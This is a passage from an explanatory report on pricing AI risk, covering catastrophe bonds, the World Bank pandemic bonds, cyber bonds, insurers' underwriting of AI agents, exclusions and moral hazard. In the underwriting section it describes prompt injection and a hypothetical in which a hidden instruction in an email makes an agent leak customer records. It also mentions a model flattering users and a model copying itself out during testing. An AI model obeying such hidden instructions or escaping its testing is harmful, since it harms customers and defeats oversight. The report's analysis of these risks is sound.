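exp(−aR) = 1 − (1 − exp(−ar))/(1 − p).

The table shows the result for the illustrative values a = 1 and r = 1.04. The third column gives the return that would satisfy an investor who cared only about the average outcome. The last column gives the probability a newspaper would infer from the actual return if it assumed all investors were like that.

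| Probability of the trigger, p | Return the investor demands, R | Return if she cared only about the average | Probability a newspaper would infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.078 | 1.061 | 3.5% |
| 5% | 1.141 | 1.095 | 8.9% |
| 10% | 1.267 | 1.156 | 17.9% |
| 20% | 1.651 | 1.300 | 37.0% |
| 30% | 2.572 | 1.486 | 59.6% |

If the probability of losing everything is above about 35%, no return is high enough to persuade the investor to buy the bond. The value she puts on money can never exceed 1, however much she earns, so even an enormous return cannot make up for a large enough chance of losing everything. Papyshev and colleagues interpret this as a developer trying to shift too much of its risk to investors. The exact limit depends on the formula assumed for the investor's preferences.

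In the model, the return R falls as the expected impact μ rises, so a developer whose system is expected to do more good can borrow more cheaply. R also rises with s as long as τ is below μ, which holds for any system worth releasing. A developer can therefore cut its borrowing costs by making the system's behaviour easier to predict, even if its average impact stays the same. With τ = −10 and μ = 0, for example, reducing s from 4 to 2.5 lowers the probability of a payout from 7.6% to 1.8%, and the return from 1.203 to 1.074.

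### Whether the price could govern developers

Papyshev and colleagues conclude that markets can govern AI risks on their own if they price the unknown. Their model supports only the narrower claim that investors who believe a system is safer will accept a lower return. Whether that belief is correct depends largely on the auditors. Papyshev and colleagues propose that auditors estimate μ and s, but concede that auditors cannot predict rogue behaviour and can only certify that the developer manages its risks well. Such a certificate does not give investors a probability. AI auditors have nothing comparable to the long weather records that hurricane modellers can start from. The developer would also be paying the auditors, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

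Even well-informed investors would produce misleading prices if developers chose different triggers. The two hypothetical developers below both have μ = 0, with a and r as before.

| Developer | s | Trigger, τ | Probability of the trigger | Return demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2.5 | −10 | 1.8% | 1.074 |
| Careless | 4 | −20 | 0.7% | 1.052 |
| Careless, with Careful's trigger | 4 | −10 | 7.6% | 1.203 |

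Careless is about four times as likely as Careful to cause harm of −10 or worse, yet it pays investors less because it chose a trigger that its system will hardly ever meet.

Investors may not punish narrow triggers. Vague wording might well frighten them, since they could not tell when they would lose their money, but a precise trigger that almost never pays out is good for them and bad for victims. Someone else would have to insist on a trigger that covers serious harm. Reti and Weil mention one possibility, a regulator that requires developers to have a minimum amount of catastrophe bond cover before it licenses them. Such a regulator could also set a standard trigger, which would make the bonds' returns comparable.

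The second proposition assumes that disclosure narrows investors' beliefs without changing the average, but disclosure can also reveal bad news. If a report cut s from 4 to 2.5 but lowered investors' estimate of μ from 0 to −5, the probability of the trigger at −10 would rise from 7.6% to 11.9% and the return from 1.203 to 1.324. The developer would have been better off not publishing the report, unless investors treated its silence as a warning.

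The model also leaves out the investor's other assets. As Reti and Weil point out, an AI disaster would probably lower the value of AI companies' shares too, whereas a hurricane has little effect on the stock market. If the investor in the model would lose another half-unit on AI shares in the same event, she would demand 1.104 instead of 1.078 for a 2% risk. The higher figure would make the AI system look more dangerous, although the risk is still 2%.

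The price of a bond can also go out of date. A developer that sells a three-year bond gets one estimate of its risk, made at the time of sale, and may release several new models before the bond ends. If investors trade the bond afterwards, its price can change with the news, but the developer's costs stay the same until it sells another one. Papyshev and colleagues count the loss of the escrowed principal as an incentive for safety, but that money belongs to the investors, and a developer that has already paid for its cover might take less care.

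Reti and Weil's design deals with the timing problem more directly. The developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that rose or fell with its score on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", which independent assessors would compile from its safety practices. This would keep the developer's costs up to date, but the assessors would do the evaluating, and the market would only put a price on their score. Nobody has built the index yet. Reti's author profile on AI Frontiers lists him as the head of a start-up that measures AI risk, so he may have a commercial interest in the idea.

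They guess that the annual expected loss would be 2% and add four to six times that amount, which gives a premium of 10% to 14% of the principal. If five leading developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could hold roughly $350 million to $500 million. In their formula, a 12% premium fits either an expected loss of 2% with a multiple of five or a loss of 4% with a multiple of two. They also argue that a failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might equally mean that buyers did not understand the trigger.

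The people best placed to judge AI risk might not be able to buy the bonds. *How important is liquidity to accessing ILS capital for cyber re/insurance risk* explains that most catastrophe bonds are sold under Rule 144A, an American rule that restricts them to large institutions. An AI safety researcher who thought a bond was badly mispriced could publish her reasons but, unlike on Polymarket, could not trade on them.

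### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bonds are the best test so far of a catastrophe bond on a risk with little usable history. The Bank issued them in two classes in July 2017 to get money quickly to poor countries during an epidemic, and donor governments paid the premiums. Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112* covers the bonds' trading history, and their terms and payouts also appear in the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020).

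| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds sold | $225 million | $95 million |
| Diseases covered | Pandemic flu, coronavirus | Coronavirus, Ebola and similar viruses, Lassa fever and others |
| Modelled expected loss | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Premium | 6.9% | 11.5% |
| Most that a coronavirus could cost investors | 16.67% of principal | All of it |
| Investors' loss in 2020 | $37.5 million | $95 million |

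The premiums were 1.9 and 1.5 times the modelled loss, much less than the five to seven times that Reti and Weil expect for AI. The organisers first offered 7.25% to 8% on Class A and 12.25% to 13% on Class B, then cut both during the sale. The risk of an epidemic had not changed in those few weeks, so they presumably made the cuts because there were plenty of buyers.

The first test of the bonds was an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo. By December 2018 it had killed enough people for a 30% payout on Class B, but the trigger also required the disease to have spread across a border. By June 2019 it had reached Uganda, and the death toll of almost 1,400 would have justified a 60% payout. But the trigger also required a certain rate of growth in new cases, and the bonds never paid. The World Bank sent $61.4 million from a separate cash fund to fight this outbreak and an earlier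 one.

For COVID-19, the trigger required at least 250 cases, 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank, at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries, and a wait of 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak. More than 20% of the cases also had to be confirmed, and total cases in eligible countries had to be growing exponentially. In its first report in April 2020, the modelling firm AIR Worldwide calculated that the growth condition had not been met, seemingly in part because cases in China were falling. In a second report in mid-April, it calculated that the condition had been met on 31 March. The bonds and some related contracts then paid $195.84 million, which the World Bank divided among 64 countries. The donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums.

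Investors had expected the payout. In the last week of February, buyers were offering about 45 to 55 cents on the dollar for Class B, and by 2 March some brokers' price lists showed offers as low as 5 cents. AIR's official finding came six weeks later, so the price was a good early forecast of it. But it was a forecast of whether the contract would pay, and by then newspaper readers already knew that the epidemic was serious.

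The Class A price was less accurate. A coronavirus could cost those investors at most 16.67% of their principal, so each dollar of bonds was worth at least 83 cents unless a flu pandemic also struck before the bonds ended in July. Yet some price lists showed offers of only 75 to 80 cents. The most likely explanation is that few people wanted to buy during the crisis. Anyone who converted the price into a probability would have overestimated the danger.

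GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* blames the complicated trigger for the bonds' failure to pay for Ebola and their late payment for COVID-19. It still defends catastrophe bonds in general, citing successful earthquake bonds in Peru and Mexico. The World Bank did not renew the pandemic bonds. A trigger for AI harm would be harder to design, because the World Health Organization already counted cases and deaths, but no organisation has comparable authority to count harm from AI.

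### Cyber bonds and the CrowdStrike outage

Cyber catastrophe bonds are the existing bonds most similar to an AI bond. They cover losses from failures of computer systems, whether or not an attacker caused them. In July 2024, Artemis' *CrowdStrike outage* listed six such bonds, worth almost $589 million. Four had indemnity triggers and one had an industry-loss trigger. The sixth, a $13.75 million bond called Cumulus Re for the reinsurer Hannover Re, pays according to how long major American cloud computing regions are out of action. The insurer Beazley issued another $210 million of cyber bonds in September, and the Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body, puts the total at around $800 million.

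On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. The outage was the first big test of the cyber bonds, and the price lists that Artemis saw that day showed no notable changes.

Steady prices might have meant that investors judged the bonds safe, but Artemis thought it just as possible that investors did not yet know what to think, and doubted that anyone could have sold a cyber bond that day. In its reader poll, 22% saw no threat to the bonds and 55% said that a threat was possible but they needed more information. Some investors had believed that only a deliberate attack could cost them money. Some time later, an investment manager quoted by Artemis still saw no significant price changes and said that many investors might not clearly understand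 what would trigger the bonds.

The size of the loss was uncertain as well. Artemis reported that Beazley's bonds were thought to cover its losses above $500 million and that analysts put its share of the market at about 8%, so insurers as a whole would have had to lose about $6.25 billion before the bonds were at risk. Early estimates ran to several billion dollars, and the higher ones reached that level. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated only $540 million to $1.08 billion, according to Artemis, which would have cost Beazley at most about $86 million. If that estimate was correct, the steady price was right. But a price that nobody can trade at is a broker's opinion, and it would probably have been much the same if the investors had been wrong.

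Cumulus Re also shows how narrow a parametric trigger can be. One of the worst computer failures on record was unlikely to count towards its trigger because the cloud services stayed up. Similarly, an AI bond that paid out only when a developer's service went offline would not cover the harm from a model that worked perfectly and helped criminals empty bank accounts.

### Why there is no AI catastrophe bond yet

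Probably nobody has sold a catastrophe bond on harm from AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., June 2026) stated that none existed for the risk it studied, a failure of one widely used AI model that harms many companies at once. A small private sale later in the year might have gone unreported, because private bonds need not be advertised.

Leung and colleagues think catastrophe bonds for AI are held back by the lack of an accepted parametric trigger. A hurricane's wind speed roughly tracks the damage, but an AI model can fail in ways that have no natural scale. An outage, the withdrawal of a faulty version or a company's own incident report may have little connection with what insurers pay. Of the six ways of covering the risk that they compared, they expect catastrophe bonds to appear fifth, ahead of only a government guarantee. In their view, bonds will become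 plausible once there is enough incident data to define a trigger and enough losses to convince insurers that the problem is real. The bonds would then be least available for new kinds of harm, where an early estimate would be especially useful.

### What shares and ordinary debt can tell

Investors already trade the shares and debt of some AI developers every day, but safety risk is hard to infer from those prices because they also reflect everything else about the company. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance this year of an accident that would halve its value. If the chance doubled, the expected loss to shareholders would rise from $5 billion to $10 billion, and the shares should fall by about 0.5%. A rival's product launch or a change in interest rates could easily move the share price by more than that on the same day.

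The same news can also push the price in both directions. A model that is better at breaking into computer networks is probably also better at writing software, and shareholders might gain more from the sales than they lose from the added danger. Some developers belong to much larger companies, such as Alphabet, whose share price depends heavily on Google's advertising business. Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth, so if an accident at the imaginary developer did $4 trillion of damage, at least three quarters of the harm would fall on other people and have no effect on the share price.

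Interest rates on ordinary loans to an AI developer may barely reflect the risk of smaller accidents, because shareholders absorb losses first. An accident that cost the developer a tenth of its value might hardly affect its ability to repay its debts. A lender who thought that a ruinous accident had become one percentage point more likely, and would cost her 60% of her loan, would want about 0.6 points more interest a year. She would want the same increase if she thought that ordinary bankruptcy had become one point more likely, so nobody could tell from the interest rate alone which risk she thought had risen.

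Some economists have tried to infer investors' beliefs about AI from the price of government debt, which does not depend on one company's fortunes. According to MIT Sloan, Isaiah Andrews of MIT and a colleague studied how AI model releases affected long-term assets such as US Treasury bonds, to learn whether investors expect AI to transform living standards or to threaten human survival. In standard economic theory, both beliefs raise long-term interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer, or dead, have less reason to save. A rise in rates after a release could therefore reflect either belief.

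## How insurers assess and price AI risk

Unlike someone buying a company's shares or debt, an insurer can question the company and test its AI system before setting a price. Insurers call this underwriting. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from July 2026, gives the most detailed account of how it might work for AI agents. Its lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them. Other contributors come from insurers, brokers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI. Much of the paper is a plan, and insurers do not yet do everything it recommends.

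### One policy, from application to price

Suppose an online retailer wants to insure an AI agent that answers customers' questions and pays refunds. The retailer built the agent on a model that it rents from a large developer, and it wants cover of up to $1 million. (The retailer and its figures are invented.)

A retailer seeking insurance for an AI agent first fills in an application. The insurer asks the usual questions about revenue and customers, then asks whether the agent deals with the public, whether it recommends refunds or pays them itself, and when a person steps in. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that some of the most useful questions concern the staff in charge of the agent, including whether they can explain its safeguards.

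Underwriters should know the "rule of two", a safeguard that limits an agent to two of three abilities: reading material from outsiders, seeing private data, and sending messages out or making important changes. An agent with all three is vulnerable to "prompt injection", in which an outsider hides an instruction in a message and the agent follows it. The retailer's agent breaks the rule because it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and pays out money. The underwriter would want to know what the retailer does to reduce this risk.

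Applicants sometimes answer such questions wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, and underwriters may be too trusting. Nearly half of the Lloyd's of London underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for overseeing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, and underwriters turn away some careless applicants, so the real gap may be smaller than these figures suggest.

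The underwriter may therefore ask for technical tests. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes four kinds. Benchmarks compare the agent with others on standard questions. Performance evaluations measure how often it fails at its actual job. In red teaming, testers try to make it misbehave. In chaos testing, they deliberately break part of the system, for example by feeding the agent false order records, to see whether the damage spreads. According to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, insurers often base AI policies on simulated tests of how likely errors are.

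Insurers must then use the test results to estimate losses in money. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) argues that earlier work on insuring AI mostly left this step out, and proposes a way to estimate the loss figures a contract needs from an agent's observed behaviour. Estimating losses is much easier for common failures than for rare ones.

Suppose a retailer's AI agent handles 200,000 conversations a year, and in 2,000 simulated conversations it promises ten refunds it should not have. That suggests about 1,000 bad promises a year, which at $50 each would cost $50,000. The retailer can budget for that, but it wants insurance for rarer, larger losses, such as a leak of customer records that has a 1% chance of happening in a year and would cost $1 million. At that rate, the agent would cause a leak about once in 20 million conversations. If no leak occurs in the 2,000 simulated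 conversations, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.15% per conversation, which would still allow 300 leaks a year.

Red teaming helps because testers look for failures instead of waiting for them to happen. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats it as a way to find the upper limit of a loss. But red teamers find only the worst failure they managed to cause, and a more skilled attacker might cause a worse one.

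So the underwriter has to judge the 1% partly by experience. Insurers have done this well at least once. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, and a later study found that this was the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period estimated one per 20,000 years. But this is a single success, cited by people who want to insure AI, and reactor designs changed far more slowly than AI models do.

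With an estimate in hand, the insurer can set the premium:

P = E + C + rK

E is the expected loss, and C is the cost of selling the policy, testing the agent and handling claims. K is the capital the insurer keeps ready for a bad year, and r is the yearly return its investors want on that capital. The retailer's expected loss is 1% of $1 million, or $10,000. Suppose C is $4,000 and r is 10%.

K, the capital held per client, depends on the insurer's other clients. Suppose the insurer has 1,000 clients just like the retailer and wants to be able to pay every claim in 199 years out of 200. If the clients' failures are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year, and there will be more than 19 in fewer than one year in 200. The expected-loss part of the premiums pays for ten claims, so the insurer's capital must cover the other nine. That takes $9 million, or $9,000 per client. A 10%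 return on $9,000 is $900, which brings the retailer's premium to $14,900.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* calculates a premium by multiplying the cost of a failure, its probability and the amount of use by factors for the type of system, the business sector and the danger that many customers fail together. It then allows for profit. This formula is useful for comparing customers, but it makes the charge for joint failures proportional to the expected loss. An insurer may need a great deal of capital against a joint failure that adds very little to its expected loss, and a formula that adds the charge for joint failures separately shows this more clearly.

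The amount of AI use matters, but insurers usually base premiums on a client's size or revenue. A retailer whose sales stayed flat could run several times as many AI conversations as the year before, and a premium based on its sales would not reflect the increase. AIUC compiled rough indexes of AI incidents and AI use from 2023 to 2025. Incidents about doubled each year, while use grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80% over the period. AIUC warns that its data are too noisy for firm conclusions.

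### When clients share a model

The retailer and the insurer's other clients may all rent the same model. If they do, the insurer faces a 1% chance each year that the model fails and causes 1,000 claims at once, instead of about ten claims every year. The premium is very different, though the average number of claims is the same. In the table, each client's yearly chance of a $1 million loss stays at about 1%, and only the way the failures are linked changes.

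| How clients fail | Average claims a year | Claims the insurer must be able to pay | Capital per client | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 | 19 | $9,000 | $14,900 |
| In four groups of 250, each sharing a model | 10 | 250 | $240,000 | $38,000 |
| All together, sharing one model | 10 | 1,000 | $990,000 | $113,000 |
| Nearly always independently, but with a 0.1% chance that all fail together | 10 | 18 | $8,000 | $14,800 |

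If all the clients use the same model, the insurer has to hold almost the full $1 million for each client, as the investors in a catastrophe bond do, and the premium rises to 11% of the sum insured. Few retailers would pay that for protection against a 1% risk. Spreading the clients over four models cuts the premium by two thirds.

The last row is the most worrying because an insurer that prepares for the worst year in 200 has no reason to prepare for an event that comes once in 1,000 years. It therefore charges $100 less than it would if all failures were independent, although it could face $1 billion in claims with about $18 million to pay them. An outsider who saw the price would think these clients slightly safer than clients whose failures are independent.

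To price the risk of an AI catastrophe, an insurer needs an estimate of the catastrophe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* urges the firms that model hurricanes and cyber attacks to build AI scenarios with estimated losses. It also reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supply over 80% of the models that businesses rent.

Some AI failures have come close to causing losses at many companies at once. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later after users complained that it flattered them and encouraged delusions. Researchers also found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce. Neither episode is known to have produced a wave of claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* considers the risk of joint losses low or manageable for now but expects it to grow quickly. It notes that most companies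 building on these models keep a backup model from another developer. A backup helps when a model goes offline, but it can't undo the harm from a wrong answer or a data leak.

Clients can also have losses at the same time even if they use different AI models. If a court held companies liable for everything their AI agents promised, every insurer whose clients use such agents would face higher claims at once. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways AI could cause losses to build up across different kinds of insurance.

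Insurers seem to worry more about many simultaneous claims than about one large loss. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. He said it could not price a fault in a widely used model that led to thousands of claims at once.

### Exclusions, monitoring and a claim

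For now, insurers deal with this problem mainly by keeping limits low and refusing to cover failures of the rented model. If the retailer's insurer excludes those failures, and they made up a tenth of the retailer's risk, the insurer's expected loss falls to $9,000 and the premium to $13,900. The retailer still bears the excluded risk, but the premium no longer includes any estimate of it.

Such an exclusion is hard to enforce because, after a loss, the insurer must decide whether the fault lay in the model or in what the retailer built on it. The insurer might run the same requests through the model alone, or check whether the retailer's instructions pushed the agent towards the mistake. If the retailer kept no records, the two sides will have little evidence to settle the dispute.

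According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, some AI policies cover only a model that the customer has named in advance, and only for its stated purpose. If the retailer switched to a newer model in April, it might lose its cover. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which might include every agent built on a large language model.

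The policy's wording also determines whether related losses count as one event or several. Suppose the policy pays up to $1 million per event, and one error in the retailer's data leads its agent to give 30 business customers the same bad advice, costing each $100,000. The insurer pays $1 million if this counts as one event and $3 million if it counts as 30. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars in insurance payments depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two.

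Once the policy starts, the insurer can repeat the tests and help the retailer fix any problems they reveal. In the longer term, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that model developers and cloud companies automatically send insurers records, as some drivers' cars already do for motor insurers. These might show which version of the model the retailer uses, whether it has switched off a safety filter, and how often its agent makes payments. The data would be cheap to collect, but the developer would benefit from records that suggested the retailer was at fault rather than its own model.

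Now suppose that in June a hidden instruction in a customer's email makes the agent send out 40,000 customer records.

1. The retailer calls the insurer's emergency line. Lawyers and public relations advisers come from a panel that the insurer has approved in advance, as with a cyber attack. An AI specialist shuts the agent down or restores an earlier version.
2. An investigator reconstructs what happened from the records of what the agent read and did. If the instruction came from a web page, somebody may have changed or deleted the page since.
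3. The insurer compares the result with the application. If the retailer had written that staff approved every large transfer of data, and the records show that nobody did, the insurer may refuse to pay.
4. If the policy covers the loss, the insurer pays up to the $1 million limit.
5. In January the insurer decides whether to renew the policy and at what price.

Claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices. By then, an insured retailer may have changed its AI model several times.

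### What AIUC-1 tests

AIUC publishes a standard, AIUC-1, that is meant to shorten underwriting. A company that wants to sell or use an AI agent has an auditor check the agent against the standard, and an underwriter can rely on the certificate instead of assessing the agent from scratch.

The standard covers the security, safety and reliability of agents that businesses use. To address false answers, for example, it requires safeguards such as citations that the user can see and a filter that checks whether a source supports the agent's answer. To be certified, an agent must also reach set scores in standard performance tests, which a third party runs every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter.

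*Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares AIUC-1 with three other standards and frameworks. ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization, will probably change about every five years. It requires companies to test reliability but sets no minimum score, and it does not specifically mention false answers. The other two, from the American standards agency NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance, also set no minimum scores. AIUC staff made the comparison and disclose their conflict of interest. Co-authors from elsewhere checked it but did not endorse AIUC-1.

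The paper also describes a more general scheme in which auditors repeat the technical tests about every quarter and check all of a company's practices once a year. The company would have time to fix any problem before the insurer raised the premium or declined to renew the policy.

A quarterly test is much better than a yearly questionnaire for an agent that changes every few weeks, but it can measure only failures that are common enough to show up in a test or that red teamers already know how to cause. AIUC-1 has no requirements for the developer of the underlying model or the cloud company that runs it, so insurers can learn little from a certificate about the shared failures that make the premiums in the table so different.

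### Whether a premium is a running estimate

If insurers continuously updated premiums to reflect an AI system's risk, outsiders could track that risk through one number. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes what continuous assessment would require, though it proposes audits, not premiums. Auditors would examine slow-changing things such as management periodically and after a new release or serious incident. Software would monitor the parts that change daily. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically when any of them stopped being true.

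An annual premium does none of this. Suppose the retailer changes its model in April and the chance of a leak doubles to 2%. Its premium stays at $14,900 until January, when it should rise to about $25,000. Quarterly tests might alert the insurer by the end of June, but leaks are so rare that this is unlikely unless the new model also makes more ordinary mistakes. A clause that limits coverage to a named model comes closest to the automatic expiry that Brundage and colleagues want, but it ends the old assessment without producing a new one.

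| Information | How often somebody updates it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Application form | Usually once a year | The insurer and broker |
| Premium | Usually once a year | The insurer, broker and customer |
| AIUC-1 technical tests | Every quarter | The customer, and any insurer it shows the scores to |
| Usage records from model developers (proposed) | Continuously | The developer and insurer |
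| Audit of a leading AI developer (proposed) | Continuously for some parts, and after major changes | The auditor and company, with a summary for the public |

Even if premiums changed daily, it would be hard to infer the risk from them. The retailer's real risk is 1%, but its premium, taken as a probability, would suggest 1.5% if the insurer's clients failed independently and 11.3% if they all shared one model. Premiums also depend on conditions in the insurance market. Cyber insurers raised their prices abruptly in 2020 and 2021 after a surge of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. When insurers compete hard for business, they may charge too little.

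Most premiums are private too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that regulators require insurers to report how many AI policies they sell, how much they collect in premiums and how much they pay in claims, as American regulators already do for cyber insurance. The public would then have useful industry totals, but not the price of insuring any one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments buy only from leading AI developers that have insurance explicitly covering AI risks. This might create a premium for each of those developers, but someone would still have to publish it.

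Insurance is more useful as a reason to keep testing AI systems than as a source of a single up-to-date risk estimate. The test scores are more informative than the price and are available sooner.

### What insurers sell now

Many businesses already have some insurance against losses from AI without knowing it. Insurers wrote older policies before AI agents existed, so these policies neither explicitly include nor exclude them. The industry calls this silent cover. If an attacker's email gets a retailer's AI agent to leak records, the retailer might claim on its ordinary cyber policy, which pays for "unauthorized access" to its computers. Leung and colleagues give this as an example of a likely dispute, since the attacker only sent an email and the agent had permission to see the records.

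PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) credits AIUC with finding that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI sits in silent cover, meaning policies that never mention AI. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* took the figure from Aon, and Hindustan Times also attributes it to Aon. The figure can only be an estimate, because insurers do not separate AI losses from other losses under these policies. PYMNTS also reports that some people in the industry think such warnings are overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

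Insurers have begun to remove silent cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. One version excludes both injuries and harms such as defamation, while the other excludes only harms such as defamation. Bloomberg Law cites an unnamed reviewer's count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for such policies across 49 states by mid-2026. That is about 48 per state if the reviewer counted each state's filings separately.

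A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not require it to. According to AI Central, AIG told a regulator that it had no plans to use its exclusion immediately. Regulators had approved more than 80% of these exclusion forms by the spring, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The broker Marsh opposes the exclusions and has told insurers it will advise clients to buy elsewhere if an insurer imposes them.

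A smaller group of insurers sells policies that cover AI explicitly. Leung and colleagues compared 55 ways AI can cause a loss with 26 insurance products, older policies and exclusions, and found that insurers emphasise different dangers. Munich Re concentrates on models whose performance declines over time, Armilla on false answers and wider liability, and Coalition on deepfakes. Their premiums would therefore reflect different risks even if they were public. Leung and colleagues relied on insurers' public statements, and call their count of covered dangers an upper limit.

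Insurers offer only small amounts of cover for AI risk. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, a spokesman told the Wall Street Journal. By comparison, the solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google for at least $110 million, claiming that Google's AI search summaries described a nonexistent lawsuit against it. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched a policy for small businesses in March 2026, and QBE covers fines under the European Union's AI Act for customers that can show they follow the Act's rules.

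In September 2026, RAND published a study of AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings. False or misleading information was the most common harm in the incidents, while the lawsuits were concentrated on intellectual property, such as the use of copyrighted books to train models. An insurer pays mainly when somebody sues, so a liability premium may reflect copyright law more than the most common harm. It may be an even weaker guide to dangers that nobody has yet experienced.

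Many of the figures in this market come from people with something to sell.

| Figure or claim | Source | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Cover of up to $50 million | Munich Re | Sells the policy |
| Over 90% of AI exposure in silent cover | Aon | Earns money from arranging insurance |
| Explicit cover for AI agents could reach billions of dollars per customer by 2030 | *Underwriting the Agent Economy* | Lead author works for AIUC |
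| Large AI developers face liabilities of tens of billions of dollars or more | Insurers specialising in AI, in Hindustan Times | Sell AI policies |
| 2,369 exclusions filed | Unnamed review, in Bloomberg Law | Unknown |
| Incidents and lawsuits concern different harms | RAND | Non-profit research body |

The $50 million limit is the most reliable of the sellers' figures, since a customer could check it by asking for a quote. Forecasts of enormous liabilities deserve more doubt because they also give customers a reason to buy insurance.

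Anthropic, as a buyer of insurance, also describes a shortage. In the registration statement for its public share offering, quoted by National Law Review, it warns investors that its insurance may not cover all the harm from misuse of its models or from the models' own behaviour. It says that after a catastrophe, any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the money or expertise to cover the loss. Anthropic adds that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI risks on reasonable terms, or at all.

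Companies have a legal reason to list every possible danger in such a document, so the warning does not show that Anthropic has tried to buy cover and failed. It is, however, consistent with what the insurers say about their limits. Insurers may not sell policies for the largest losses at all, in which case there would be no premium from which to estimate the risk.

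## Whether insurance makes AI safer, and who covers the largest losses

An insurer's assessment could be useful even if outsiders never see the premium, because it might persuade the insured company to take more care. But insurance can also create moral hazard, where the company becomes more careless because someone else now bears the loss.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer faces a 2% chance each year of an accident that would cost $2 billion, and a safeguard costing $20 million a year would cut the chance to 0.5%. The safeguard would prevent an average of $30 million in losses a year, so a developer that has to pay for its own accidents will buy it. If an insurer covers the accident for a fixed premium, the developer saves nothing by buying the safeguard, so it probably won't. If the insurer cuts the premium by $30 million when the safeguard is in place, the developer again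 has a reason to buy it.

In this example, the insurer can at best restore the care that the developer would have taken without insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance can reduce harm only if something else has already made the company careless. He applies the argument to frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. His employer, AIUC, did not fund the paper. Trout is also the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

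Trout expects frontier developers to neglect mainly the rare disasters that hurt people other than their customers. A developer whose chatbot gives wrong answers loses sales, so it already has a reason to improve them. It has less reason to stop a model in testing from copying itself to other computers and committing crimes, because customers rarely pay extra for protection against something that has never happened. An unprofitable start-up may also worry more about falling behind its competitors this year than about a disaster that will probably never happen, and safety research helps rivals who did not pay for it.

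### What an insurer would need

Unless an insurer can tell how careful a developer is, it will charge careful and careless developers the same. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could do this for AI companies, and Trout concedes that it would be very hard. Insurers would probably base premiums on a developer's size and the industries it serves. Such premiums might discourage a developer from expanding too fast, but they would not reward it for building a safer model.

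Frontier developers have the advantage as clients that there are few of them. Insurers told Trout that they give disproportionate attention to policies above about $100 million. Insurers often enter a new market by selling small policies and learning from the claims, but they can't wait to learn from a disaster, so large cover would force them to study the danger in advance. They have priced some known dangers well, such as reactor accidents, even though they could not measure them precisely. They did badly with dangers they had not considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

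The insurer must also be able to reduce the risk. Besides adjusting the premium, it can inspect the client, pay for safety research, or refuse cover until the client adopts a safeguard, such as protection against prompt injection. However, a liability insurer pays for successful lawsuits, so it can also save money by helping a client hide its mistakes. Trout cites evidence from Schwarcz and Wolff that cyber insurers have hired lawyers who keep damaging information secret. He therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. The developer then gains much less by hiding evidence of carelessness.

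Insurers invest more in safety if they can keep the savings. Suppose an insurer spends $5 million learning how to stop AI agents from leaking data. Once its clients use the method, a rival that spent nothing can offer them cheaper policies. American car insurers overcame this problem by jointly funding a research institute that tests how well cars protect people in crashes. Trout attributes their success partly to the small number of companies that had to agree, but says such cooperation is unusual.

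A single insurer for all the frontier developers would keep more of the savings, but it might also have a reason to hold safety standards down. Under negligence law, a company usually pays only if it took less care than is normal in its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry could save money by keeping that norm low. Strict liability would remove this incentive too.

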